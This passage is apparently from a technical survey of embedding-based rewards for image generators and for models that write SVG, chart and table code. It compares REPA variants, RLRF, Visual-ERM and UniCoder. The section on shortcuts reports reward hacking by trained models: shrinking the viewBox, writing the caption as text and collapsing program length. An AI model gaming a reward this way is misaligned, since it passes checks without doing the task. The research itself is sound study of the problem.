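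Their alternative, the directional loss, keeps a frozen copy of the original generator. Both generators receive the same random input, and the program subtracts the embedding of the original image from that of the new one. It also subtracts the embedding of the old description ("photo") from that of the new one ("sketch"). The loss is:

L = 1 − cos(new image − original image, new text − old text)

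Subtraction removes any constant offset that all image embeddings share, and likewise for text embeddings, so the generator doesn't have to close CLIP's modality gap to minimise the loss. The loss also penalises collapse to a single image. Suppose two original images have embeddings at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in some plane, and the text direction is (0, 1). Moving the embeddings to (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives both image directions a cosine of 1 with the text direction. Moving both embeddings to (0.5, 1) gives image directions of (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1), and the cosines fall to 0.89.

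The encoder is also harder to exploit, because the generator has to find changes that work for many different starting images. But the loss still depends on CLIP embeddings, so a pattern that moves most of them in the desired direction would satisfy it. The directional loss also does not depend on how far an embedding moves, so a barely visible change in the right direction scores as well as a complete one.

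### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept CLIP fixed and changed how the program describes the image. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they wrote the image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all components, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The program follows the gradient for all components at once. At each of 100 steps, it averages the score over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and overlaid with random noise.

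Of the three set-ups compared, plain pixel ascent gives a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifted, noisy copies and the extra CLIP models gives an image with some structure but little coherence. Also adding the multi-resolution description gives a recognisable picture. The last two set-ups differ only in how the program describes the image, so the final improvement can't come from a better encoder or a different score.

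A row of four pixels shows why the description matters. Suppose the gradient for the pixels is (5, −3, 5, −3), which is mostly an alternating pattern of size 4 with an average of only 1. Now add a component with two values, each copied to two neighbouring pixels, and one with a single value copied to all four. The gradient for a copied value is the sum over its pixels, which is 2 for each of the two values and 4 for the single one. Leaving the tanh aside, a step then changes the pixels in proportion to:

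(5, −3, 5, −3) + (2, 2, 2, 2) + (4, 4, 4, 4) = (11, 3, 11, 3)

The average has grown from 1 to 7, but the alternating pattern still has a size of 4. Broad changes now dominate the step because several components add up to produce them. This favours the large shapes and smooth areas that natural images contain. Fort and Whitaker report that the balance of coarse and fine detail in their images matches that of natural photographs.

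The full-resolution component can still produce any of the high-scoring noise-like images, and CLIP would score them as before, but gradient ascent now follows a different path. The failure of plain pixel ascent therefore depends on how the image is parameterised as well as on the encoder, and it does not show that CLIP's features lack information about what natural pictures look like. A generator is also a parameterisation, since it can produce some images easily and others hardly at all. A plotting library is even more restrictive, because no ordinary chart program produces noise.

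A recognisable picture can still get a high score in unwanted ways. Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target because images that spell out the prompt otherwise tend to score well with CLIP. They gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to keep several images from overlapping. They also note that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

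The target can also be the embedding of a reference image, as in a visual reward. The reconstructions recovered the main elements of a scene and often its style, which is impressive for an embedding of 512 numbers. But a chart can have the right elements and style and still have the wrong bar heights.

### Matching a whole collection of real images

When the target is a single embedding, the optimiser can produce any image that matches it. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) also sends gradients through a frozen feature extractor, but compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. The loss, the Sinkhorn divergence, is based on the smallest total squared distance the generated features would have to move to match the real ones. Its gradient moves each generated feature vector towards a weighted average of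 real vectors. A correction for the distances among the generated vectors keeps them from bunching together.

With self-supervised features, this loss gave an FID on ImageNet (computed from Inception-V3 features; lower is better) 39 times lower than the same kind of training without them. Each output must now fit among many real images, so producing one high-scoring picture is no longer enough to minimize the loss.

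The choice of features still matters. When Van Assel and colleagues trained on Inception features, FID improved but the samples looked worse, which they call metric hacking. Training and evaluation both relied on Inception features, so neither penalized image flaws that those features miss. This is also a reason for caution about the experiments that follow, nearly all of which measure success by FID.

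### Aligning hidden features while denoising

A diffusion model learns to make images by removing noise. In the version that Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, mainly studied, an autoencoder first compresses a real image into a smaller array z. The program then mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy input = (1 − t) z + t ε

At t = 0 the input is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A transformer receives the noisy input and predicts ε − z, and the denoising loss is the squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the trained network repeatedly, 250 times in most of these experiments.

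Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, adds a second term. DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a patch token yₙ for each position n. A small trainable network projects the transformer's hidden vector at the same position to a vector pₙ of matching size. The combined loss is:

L = denoising loss − λ × average over n of cos(yₙ, pₙ)

For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the average covers 256 positions. The weight λ is usually 0.5, and the hidden vectors come from the eighth layer of the transformer.

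The gradient of this cosine flows through the small projection network into the first eight layers of the generator. It never passes through DINOv2, and the targets yₙ are constants during training. Because DINOv2 processes only real images, the gradient can't steer the generator toward pictures that DINOv2 embeds poorly.

The table shows the FID of SiT-XL, the largest model of this kind in their tests, on ImageNet.

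| Training | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Without REPA | 400,000 | 17.2 |
| Without REPA | 7 million | 8.3 |
| With REPA | 400,000 | 7.9 |
| With REPA | 1 million | 6.4 |
| With REPA | 4 million | 5.9 |

With REPA, the model needed 400,000 steps to beat the result that took 7 million steps without it. The reported speed-up of 17.5 times is the ratio of these step counts, so it excludes the compute used to run DINOv2.

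The result hardly depends on λ. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 changed FID from 7.9 to 7.8. The choice of layer matters more. In a smaller model, moving the alignment from layer 8 to layer 16 raised a linear classifier's accuracy on the aligned features from 68.1% to 71.1%, but FID worsened from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be free to produce fine detail. Making hidden features more like DINOv2's in how well they predict an image's category therefore does not always improve the generated images.

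### What the denoising loss does and does not secure

The denoising loss compares the network's prediction with the actual image and noise behind each input. For a noisy input, the best prediction is the average of the real images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each is. A network that predicted these averages perfectly would generate images with the same distribution as the training data, apart from small errors from the finite number of sampling steps. If the generator lost information about the image by distorting its hidden features to raise the cosine similarity, its denoising error would rise.

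This protection depends on both the loss and the real image. If a program replaced yₙ with the embedding of the generator's own finished output, or let the gradient flow back from that output through DINOv2, the generator could raise the cosine by changing the picture, as in plain pixel ascent. In REPA, it can raise the cosine only by predicting the clean image's DINOv2 embedding from a noisy input.

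Training never scores a finished sample. Each step starts from a noisy version of a real image, while generation starts from noise and builds on the network's own earlier predictions, including its mistakes. The loss is also an average over many images and pixels. If a hand has six fingers, the error affects only a few patches, so correcting it lowers the loss very little. A realistic picture can also be the wrong one. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet models receive a category such as "golden retriever", so nothing in their training requires them to produce a particular dog, and a low FID does not mean that they do.

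The alignment term may also interfere with denoising. If the first eight layers had enough capacity to minimize both losses, adding the cosine would not increase the denoising error. In a finite network, it can pull features away from those useful for denoising, and λ determines how much the denoising error can increase in exchange for a higher cosine.

### When alignment stops helping

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, looked for this competition by comparing the gradients of the two losses. A small step that improves alignment also improves denoising if the cosine between the gradients is positive, and makes it worse if the cosine is negative. They measured this cosine in the eighth layer on 960 ImageNet images. The table gives their results for inputs with little noise, where the network has to restore fine detail.

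| Training steps | Gradient cosine at t = 0.02 | Gradient cosine at t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| 200,000 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| 300,000 | −0.024 | −0.012 |
| 400,000 | −0.124 | 0.013 |
| 500,000 | 0.035 | −0.041 |
| 600,000 | −0.119 | 0.037 |
| 4 million | −0.207 | −0.494 |

Wang and colleagues divide training into a phase of help up to 200,000 steps, a neutral phase up to 400,000 and a phase of conflict after that, but the measurements fit these phases only loosely. Even at the start, the cosine is 0.069, which puts the gradients 86 degrees apart, and its sign changes several times between 300,000 and 600,000 steps. The conflict is clear only at 4 million steps, where the angle at t = 0.10 is about 120 degrees.

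They attribute the conflict to DINOv2's features, which contain less detail about fine texture than a generator eventually needs because DINOv2 was trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of an image. When they gave DINOv2 blurred copies of the training images, they found almost the same early benefit, so the early benefit comes mostly from coarse structure.

Their remedy, HASTE, stops the alignment partway through training. It also adds a loss that copies DINOv2's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. After 500,000 steps, SiT-XL had an FID of 7.5 with REPA alone, 8.1 with both alignment losses throughout, and 5.3 when both losses stopped at 250,000 steps. The fair test of stopping compares 8.1 with 5.3, because those runs used the same losses up to the stop.

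However, at 400,000 steps the run without a stop had an FID of 5.5, better than the stopped run's 7.3. Within another 100,000 steps, the stopped run was ahead. Swings of this size make it hard to say how much stopping helps. In Yu and colleagues' own experiments, FID kept improving up to 4 million steps with the alignment always on.

With guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the influence of the category, HASTE reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 passes through the data, while REPA took 800 passes to reach the same FID. There is good evidence that alignment becomes less useful, and stopping it saves training time. There is weaker evidence that leaving it on for longer makes the final generator worse.

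### Global meaning or spatial structure

Yu and colleagues saw better generation with encoders whose features classified images more accurately. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this with 27 encoders and found only a weak relationship. The absolute correlation between an encoder's classification accuracy and the generator's FID was 0.26, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for four measures of spatial structure.

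Their default measure is the average cosine between patch tokens of the same image that are less than half the grid's width apart, minus the average for those further apart. A high value means that neighbouring patches have similar tokens while distant ones differ, as one would expect where objects have clear boundaries.

An encoder that classifies images more accurately can be a worse target for REPA. PE-Core-G classified 82.8% of images correctly from its patch tokens and gave an FID of 32.3 as a target. PE-Spatial-B, a small relative tuned for spatial tasks, classified 53.1% correctly but gave a better (lower) FID of about 21. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges, gave some improvement over training without alignment.

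Correlations across encoders can have many causes, but Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that changes only one thing. They added a multiple of DINOv2's CLS token to every patch token of the same image. At a multiple of 0.5, classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch makes the patches more alike, as in the earlier example, where a shared offset raised a cosine from 0 to 0.9. Background patches then resemble patches of the foreground object, so the target gives the generator less information about the boundary between them.

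Their improved method, iREPA, does the opposite. It subtracts part of the average patch token from every patch token, then divides by the standard deviation across patches. It also replaces the projection network with a small convolution, which combines each hidden vector with its immediate neighbours. *MiniDog* (2026), which trains a generator of dog pictures on four consumer graphics cards, subtracts 0.7 of the average. In the earlier example, this would shrink an offset of length 3 to 0.9. Before the division, the cosine between two patches with unrelated individual parts would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

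| Encoder used as target | REPA, 100,000 steps | iREPA, 100,000 steps | REPA, 400,000 steps | iREPA, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base-sized | 19.3 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3, base-sized | 21.4 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| WebSSL-1B | 25.5 | 16.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.3 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

The table gives FID for SiT-XL without guidance. iREPA improves FID in every row, most of all for encoders that did badly under REPA. By 400,000 steps, the gain with DINOv2 is only 0.24 (calculated before rounding). The choice of encoder also matters less by then. Under REPA, PE-Core-G's FID is 67% higher than DINOv2's after 100,000 steps and about a third higher after 400,000. The evidence that spatial structure matters is therefore strongest for the speed of early training.

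This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that DINOv2 supplies global context, because the two papers use "global" differently. Wang and colleagues mean coarse structure as opposed to fine texture, while Singh and colleagues mean information about the image as a whole as opposed to differences between its parts. A blurred photograph of a dog loses fine texture but still shows where the dog is. Both sets of results fit the view that the generator mainly learns a rough layout from the patch tokens. A reward that compares two CLS tokens doesn't guide the generator position by position in this way.

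### Turning the alignment into a reward

*Improving Visual Representation Alignment Generation with GRPO* replaces REPA's alignment loss with a reward. In its method, VRPO, the reward is a weighted sum of three terms: the cosine between hidden features and a DINOv2 embedding, a measure of image fidelity, and a penalty for abrupt changes in the hidden features between noise levels. The best setting uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The DINOv2 embedding combines the CLS token with the average of the patch tokens, so the reward discards the spatial arrangement that Singh and colleagues found most useful.

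The published VRPO algorithm draws a real training image, adds noise, and compares the generator's hidden features with the DINOv2 embedding of that image. It normalises rewards with a running average instead of GRPO's group average, and it keeps the denoising loss. Despite what the name suggests, the model does not generate several finished images for a program to score with DINOv2. VRPO is therefore closer to REPA than to a reward on finished samples, and its results provide little evidence about whether a cosine between a sample and a reference remains a reliable reward under reinforcement learning.

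The paper reports an FID of 4.12 for VRPO after 170,000 steps, compared with 5.93 for REPA after 400,000. But Yu and colleagues report 7.9 for their largest REPA model after 400,000 steps without guidance, and 5.9 only after 4 million. The baseline therefore can't be a straightforward repeat of their experiment, and the improvement over REPA is hard to interpret. Removing the DINOv2 term raised VRPO's FID to 5.91, a larger increase than removing either of the other two terms caused.

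The printed update rule also raises doubts, because when the reward is above average, it increases the squared error between the generator's prediction and the real image, which is the reverse of what a reward should do. Another formula multiplies the weight of the reward term by up to 1.05 at every step and never reduces it. If the reward's variance stays well above the small constant in that formula, the weight rises from 0.01 to 1 in about 95 steps. The paper's convergence proof uses the inverse of that factor, which makes the weight shrink. These may be misprints, but readers cannot tell from the published description which rule produced the reported results.

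## Rewarding models that write code for charts, tables and vector graphics

REPA can train on the gradient of a cosine because every operation between the cosine and the generator's weights is differentiable. This doesn't work for a model that writes code, because code is made of discrete tokens. Suppose the model is choosing the height of a bar and gives the token "40" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. A small change to its weights shifts these probabilities slightly, but the code still contains either 40 or 50, so the drawing either stays the same or changes abruptly.

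The average score over many samples changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Suppose the model writes "40" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4, and the resulting drawings score 0.90 and 0.97. The average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.928, and moving 0.01 of probability from "40" to "50" raises it by 0.0007. Reinforcement learning estimates this slope from samples by multiplying the gradient of each program's log-probability by the program's advantage.

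### One training step of RLRF

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method RLRF, for Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback. They first fine-tune a multimodal model to predict the next token, using 1.7 million images paired with SVG code. This stage doesn't use renderings of the model's own output. The reinforcement-learning stage uses about 16,000 images.

Each step follows the GRPO procedure described earlier, with 64 programs for each of 32 images. A sampling temperature of 1.1 makes unlikely tokens slightly more frequent, so that the 64 attempts differ. The renderer CairoSVG draws each program at the size of the original image. The reward is a weighted sum of scores that compare the drawing with the original and the program's length with that of the reference program. The training code subtracts the group's average from each reward but does not divide by the spread. Clipping uses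 a wide margin, removing any further gain once a program's probability rises to 1.4 times its old value or falls to 0.6 times.

Training took 500 such steps, or about three days on 32 GPUs, and sampling the programs was the bottleneck. Early in training, some programs repeated the same commands until they reached the token limit. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore capped generated programs in each batch at slightly more than the length of the longest reference program.

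The method's formula includes a KL penalty, but they set its coefficient to zero. In their test, the reward levelled off early with the penalty and kept rising without it. They suggest that the input image and the SVG syntax already leave the model little room to drift. But a rising reward doesn't prove that the drawings improved, and without the penalty, nothing penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. They list a possible loss of general instruction-following as a limitation.

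### What the rewards compute

The pixel reward is 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two images, after each is scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is limited to the range from −1 to 1. The mean squared difference equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the images' pixel values, so the reward is 2ρ − 1 whenever ρ is positive. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two pixel vectors once each image's mean is subtracted, so the pixel reward also measures an angle, but between pixels instead of embeddings. It ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a uniformly washed-out copy still gets the full reward.

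The second reward uses DreamSim, the similarity score tuned on human choices. The paper prints it as R = 1 − 2 × sim and describes "sim" as a similarity between −1 and 1. Under that definition, an identical picture would get the lowest possible reward, −1, and an unrelated picture with a similarity of 0 would get a reward of 1. The formula makes sense only if "sim" is a distance. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine, the reward becomes 2 cos θ − 1, which has the same form as the pixel reward. Training on DreamSim alone brought the drawings closer to the originals, which supports this reading.

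Each reward also has a version that compares outlines, which an edge detector extracts from the two images. The pixel version thickens and blurs these outlines, so a slightly misplaced line still overlaps the correct one and earns partial credit.

The last reward depends on the code's length. A program at most half as long as the reference gets 1, one of equal length gets 0.75, and one 1.5 times as long gets 0. Rewarding similarity alone doesn't discourage long code. VTracer, a conventional image-tracing program, reached a DINO score of 95.75 on the main test set, but its files were on average about 12,900 tokens longer than the references.

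### What each reward achieved

Rodriguez and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 500 complex drawings. The table shows the best value each run reached. SSIM compares local structure in the pixels, and LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed from another network's features.

| Reward | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO score (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
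|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 7.48 | 92.6 | 78.40 | 17.44 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 | 88.25 | 10.90 |
| Pixels and pixel outlines | 4.50 | 95.65 | 88.25 | 10.95 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 | 87.90 | 11.30 |
| DreamSim on outlines | 4.85 | 96.00 | 87.90 | 11.35 |
| All rewards | 4.55 | 96.00 | 88.45 | 10.75 |

DreamSim alone has only a small disadvantage in the paper's results, although the paper says it performs poorly. It cut the pixel error by 2.58, which is 95% of the reduction from the pixel reward, even though it never compares pixels directly. Its weakness is clearer in the training curves, where it levelled off early. The full combination is best or tied for best on three of the four measures, while the two pixel rewards together have the lowest pixel error. These gaps are small, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. Another table in the paper gives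 the fine-tuned model a different pixel error, 9.48, but the same three other scores, so one of the two pixel errors is probably a misprint.

Rodriguez and colleagues compute the DINO score with DINOv2, which is also part of the DreamSim model they use as a reward, so the score is not an independent check on that reward. A model could raise both by exploiting image differences that DINOv2 misses. The overlap seems to matter little in this experiment, since the pixel reward uses no encoder and still raised the DINO score to 95.85. SSIM and LPIPS are better checks because none of the rewards uses them.

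The overlap is more troubling for SVG-Icons, a set of mostly thin line drawings that the training data did not include. The full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's DINO score from 85.2 to 90.0, but its pixel error rose from 6.2 to 7.4 and its SSIM fell from 88.3 to 81.6. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a small shift in a thin black line changes many pixels, so these last two scores may understate the quality of the drawings. LPIPS improved slightly, from 13.4 to 12.1. Still, someone who needs the lines in the right place has reason to trust the pixel error over the DINO score.

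### Shortcuts that raised the reward

An SVG file sets its own drawing area in an attribute called the viewBox, and the first version of RLRF's scoring code used the viewBox to set the size of the rendered picture. During training, the model began to write viewBoxes of one unit by one unit. The renderer then produced a tiny picture, and the scoring code shrank the original image to match. The reward was high because both images had lost most of their detail. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size of the original. A better encoder would not have helped, because the detail was lost before the images were compared.

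The other hack appeared when Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model to draw from a written description. The reward included the CLIP cosine between the description and the drawing, and the model learned to write the description into the picture as text. They fixed this by stripping such text from the SVG before rendering and adding a multimodal model as a judge. Fort and Whitaker had to suppress the same effect in their CLIP-guided images. A model can't use this shortcut when the reward compares its drawing with a reference image, unless the reference contains the text. Rodriguez and colleagues also found CLIP a weak guide for this task in general, which they attribute to the drawings looking so unlike the natural images in CLIP's training data.

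In some runs the programs also became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. The length reward reaches its maximum at half the reference's length and stays there for anything shorter, so it doesn't discourage further shrinking. One possible remedy was to give programs that were too short a fixed reward of −1, but starting the length reward at a weight of 0.1 and raising it gradually proved more stable.

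### Visual-ERM: a list of errors as a reward

Simple changes to the scoring code removed these shortcuts, but they don't help when a chart renders properly and contains an error that barely changes its embedding. To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues replaced the angle with Visual-ERM, an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model that compares both pictures and lists the differences. They trained it on about 340,000 annotated pairs of charts, tables and vector graphics.

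For charts, each entry in the list has a category (structure, data, text or style), a location, a description and a severity from 1 to 3. A slightly different shade counts as 1, a missing axis label as 2, and a reversed trend or a missing data series as 3. Liu and colleagues used such a list to show what was wrong with the chart that scored above 0.99 with DINO.

The reward adds up the severities. If S is the total for one drawing and S_max is the largest total in the batch for that task, a drawing that renders successfully gets:

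reward = 1 + (1 − S / S_max)

Code that fails to render doesn't earn the first 1, and it produces no image to compare. If S_max is 10, a faultless chart gets 2.0, a chart with a slightly different font (severity 1) gets 1.9, and a chart whose top axis label reads 2,000 instead of 200 (severity 3) gets 1.7. In the invented test results given earlier, the cosine ranked the chart with the wrong label above the one with the different font.

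A drawing's reward also depends on the worst drawing in its batch. If S_max were 20, the chart with the wrong label would get a reward of 1.85. When every program for an image renders, standardising the rewards within the group cancels this effect, because all the totals are divided by the same number.

Visual-ERM's error lists are far from reliable. On VisualCritic-RewardBench, they had an F1 score of 0.42, where 1 would mean that the model found every annotated error and reported no others. The model it started from scored 0.05. If Visual-ERM overlooks an error, the drawing's reward doesn't fall, and the same is true when an encoder doesn't respond to an error. But the reward only has to rank attempts at the same picture, and an incomplete list is often enough for that.

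A list of errors can also help without any training. Liu and colleagues gave the list to the model that wrote the chart code and had it revise the code over three rounds. This raised the average chart score of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model, from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as training on the Visual-ERM reward did. When the model reviewed its own charts without the list, the score fell to 65.7. A cosine would help little here because the model couldn't tell from it what to change.

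### The same starting models with either reward

Liu and colleagues compared Visual-ERM with a DINO reward from *VinciCoder* (2025), a model that writes code for several kinds of image. This reward uses the large version of DINOv2. It scores large images in pieces, which preserves small details but is slow. A training step took 0.24 hours, compared with 0.17 for Visual-ERM, even though the encoder has only 0.3 billion parameters. VinciCoder-8B-SFT, one of the starting models below, is VinciCoder before reinforcement learning.

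| Task | Starting model | Score at the start | After training on DINO | After training on Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables | Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Vector graphics | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

Each row averages or combines that task's own measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. Visual-ERM did best in all four rows, but the DINO reward also improved chart scores. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Visual-ERM, and improved VinciCoder-8B-SFT about half as much as Visual-ERM did.

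This contradicts the same paper's description of the gains from text-based and encoder-based rewards as "illusory". That description is based partly on training curves in which these rewards rise quickly and then level off, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. But a cosine already close to 1 has little room to rise, so a plateau alone does not prove reward hacking. On ChartMimic, an existing benchmark for chart code, both starting models improved with the DINO reward.

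It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the angle. ChartMimic has a "direct" task, in which the model reproduces a chart, and a "customised" task, in which it draws new data in the style of a given chart. It also records how many programs ran. If a program that fails scores zero, dividing the overall score by the share of programs that ran gives the average score of the charts the model drew.

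| Starting model and task | Programs that ran: start, DINO, Visual-ERM | Score per running program: start, DINO, Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 82.2%, 90.8%, 92.5% | 82.4, 84.3, 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, customised | 86.8%, 91.7%, 91.5% | 82.5, 82.7, 83.6 |
| VinciCoder-8B-SFT, direct | 86.2%, 90.8%, 94.3% | 84.6, 85.6, 88.2 |
| VinciCoder-8B-SFT, customised | 86.2%, 91.5%, 95.0% | 71.8, 73.6, 75.5 |

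On the direct task, the DINO reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 8.8 points. The larger share of running programs would account for about 7 of these points even if the charts had been no better. Any reward that gives failed programs a low score can teach a model to write code that runs. The calculation probably understates the improvement in the drawings, because the charts the model used to fail on are likely harder than the rest. A training run that rewarded only successful rendering would separate the two effects. The same doubt applies to Visual-ERM, though its scores per running program are higher in every row.

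The DINO reward made the models worse at tables. They wrote each table as markup text, and one measure, TEDS, which compares the rows and cells in that text with the reference, fell from 78.9 to 62.2 on one benchmark. A table's content is almost entirely letters and digits, which DINO encoders capture poorly, and swapping two digits hardly changes the image.

Using TEDS itself as the reward did not work well either. TEDS rose only from 78.9 to 79.2, while the edit distance between the texts worsened from 23.2 to 31.6 and the overall average fell to 74.8. Visual-ERM, which like DINO uses the rendered picture, improved every table measure. The poor result with DINO is therefore not enough to show that a reward should ignore the picture.

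For vector graphics, the CLIP similarity between drawings and originals rose slightly after training on DINO, from 92.5 to 92.7, but SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9 and LPIPS worsened from 19.2 to 23.3. The drawings apparently still showed the right things but matched the originals less closely, much as in RLRF's results on icons. The overall score, which combines the three measures, fell by 1.6 points.

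### Drawing from a description

Comparing a drawing with a reference image adds less when the task is to draw from words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a text-only model, to write SVG from a caption. Their reward can contain two cosines:

reward = valid × (λ₁ × (1 + cos(caption, drawing)) / 2 + λ₂ × (1 + cos(reference image, drawing)) / 2)

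The factor "valid" is 1 if the answer has the required format and renders, and 0 otherwise. SigLIP or CLIP supplies the cosine with the caption, and DINOv2 the cosine with the reference image. The training captions came in equal parts from photographs and illustrations. Chen and colleagues removed illustrations that consisted mainly of lettering, so that the model would not learn to write text instead of drawing, the shortcut that Rodriguez and colleagues encountered.

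Some versions were trained with SigLIP alone, and others with SigLIP plus a DINOv2 model in one of four sizes, with equal weight on the two cosines. The first measure in the table comes from a model that answers questions about the drawings, and the last predicts which drawings people would prefer.

| Image-to-image encoder, in addition to SigLIP | Question-answering score | Diversity of the drawings | Predicted human preference |
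|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.596 | 0.189 | 0.175 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.595 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.595 | 0.157 | 0.178 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.597 | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.594 | 0.152 | 0.176 |

DINOv2 hardly changed the quality of the drawings, and all but its smallest version made them less varied, so Chen and colleagues report their main results with SigLIP alone. One likely reason for the small effect is that half of the reference images were photographs. For the trained model, the average DINO cosine between drawing and reference was only 0.102 in the tests on photographs, an angle of about 84 degrees, compared with 0.566 in the tests on captions of vector graphics. At such large angles, the score may depend more on how photographic a drawing looks than on whether it shows the right scene. Comparing a drawing with a single reference can also lower its score when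 it fits the caption in a different way, which would explain the loss of variety.

Training with the SigLIP reward raised the model's average score on tests of colours, shapes, positions and counts from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. The model overtook DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, at giving objects the right colours (84.3 against 72.6) but still trailed it at drawing the right total number of objects (63.4 against 83.5). This fits the caption tests, in which CLIP-type models handled colour better than number, though DeepSeek-R1 may count better simply because it is larger.

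Chen and colleagues also estimate that an early version of the model would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per caption for its best drawing to match the trained model's. This estimate is an extrapolation and uses the same SigLIP score as the training reward, so it shows how effectively training raised that score. The evidence that the drawings improved comes from the separate tests.

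The trained model often added unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake. These suit an illustration of "people at a table with cake" and probably raise its similarity to the caption, but they would be errors in a copy of a particular chart or logo.

### Rewarding elements in the code

For tasks that require an exact copy, a reward can check each element of the picture separately. *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach with two failures of CLIP. A chart with wrong axis labels and shifted data points scored 0.91, and a web page with wrong prices and product names scored 0.94. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of a correct copy and an unrelated chart or page, since 0.91 could be low for two charts. Pixel error has the opposite weakness, because a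 slightly different margin can greatly reduce the reward for a correct chart.

The UniCoder system adds a reward computed from the code. A small language model lists the attributes in the generated code and in the reference code, and the reward is the share of the reference's attributes that also appear in the generated code. For example, if the reference has four labels and two colours, and the output gets one label wrong, the reward is 5/6. That mistake lowers the reward by 0.17, far more than it is likely to lower the cosine similarity between image embeddings.

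The method description lists axis limits among the attributes, but the printed instructions for the language model cover only text and colours. If training used these instructions, the attribute reward would catch the wrong axis labels in the example but not the shifted data points. The formula also doesn't penalise extra attributes, so a chart with all the right labels and several wrong ones would still get the full reward.

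UniCoder also deals with groups in which every attempt fails. If all the rewards are zero, the advantages are zero too, and the model learns nothing from that image. So when the best reward in a group falls below a threshold, the training code replaces the worst attempt with the reference code. Unlike a plain comparison of pictures, this requires a reference program for each image.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Charts that ran | Chart elements | Vector graphics | Position on web pages | Colour on web pages |
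|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.3% | 63.4 | 70.7 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| Without the attribute reward | 83.2% | 70.4 | 76.2 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Full method | 86.4% | 76.1 | 82.3 | 0.925 | 0.908 |

The attribute reward improved every measure in the table, including position on web pages, which the printed instructions don't mention. Getting the text and colours right may also help the layout. The version without the attribute reward measured likeness only with CLIP and still clearly improved on the starting model. Zheng and colleagues apparently kept the inserted reference code in that version, so the CLIP score may account for only part of that improvement.

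### When the angle helps

The vector-graphics results suggest that an embedding reward helps most when the starting model still makes large mistakes. DreamSim alone improved all four measures for RLRF's 3-billion-parameter model, and UniCoder's version with CLIP raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.7 to 76.2. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, VinciCoder-8B-SFT began at 87.9 and got worse with DINO. An encoder would produce this pattern if it ranked a drawing with a missing shape below a complete one but could not reliably rank two nearly correct drawings. RLRF may also have suffered less from this problem because it doesn't divide by the spread of scores within a group, so images on which all 64 attempts score almost the same contribute little to its updates.

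Reinforcement learning also works less well when the starting model is too weak, because it can only reinforce good programs that the model sometimes writes. When Rodriguez and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on SVG code, RLRF reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error from 23.1 to 14.2. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 8.6, and doing both reduced it to 4.4.

Training can more easily improve a strong starting model when the angle is one of several reward terms. StarVector-1B, a model built for SVG, already had a pixel error of 4.60 and a DINO score of 96 before RLRF. Training with the combined reward lowered the error to 3.46 and raised the DINO score to 98.

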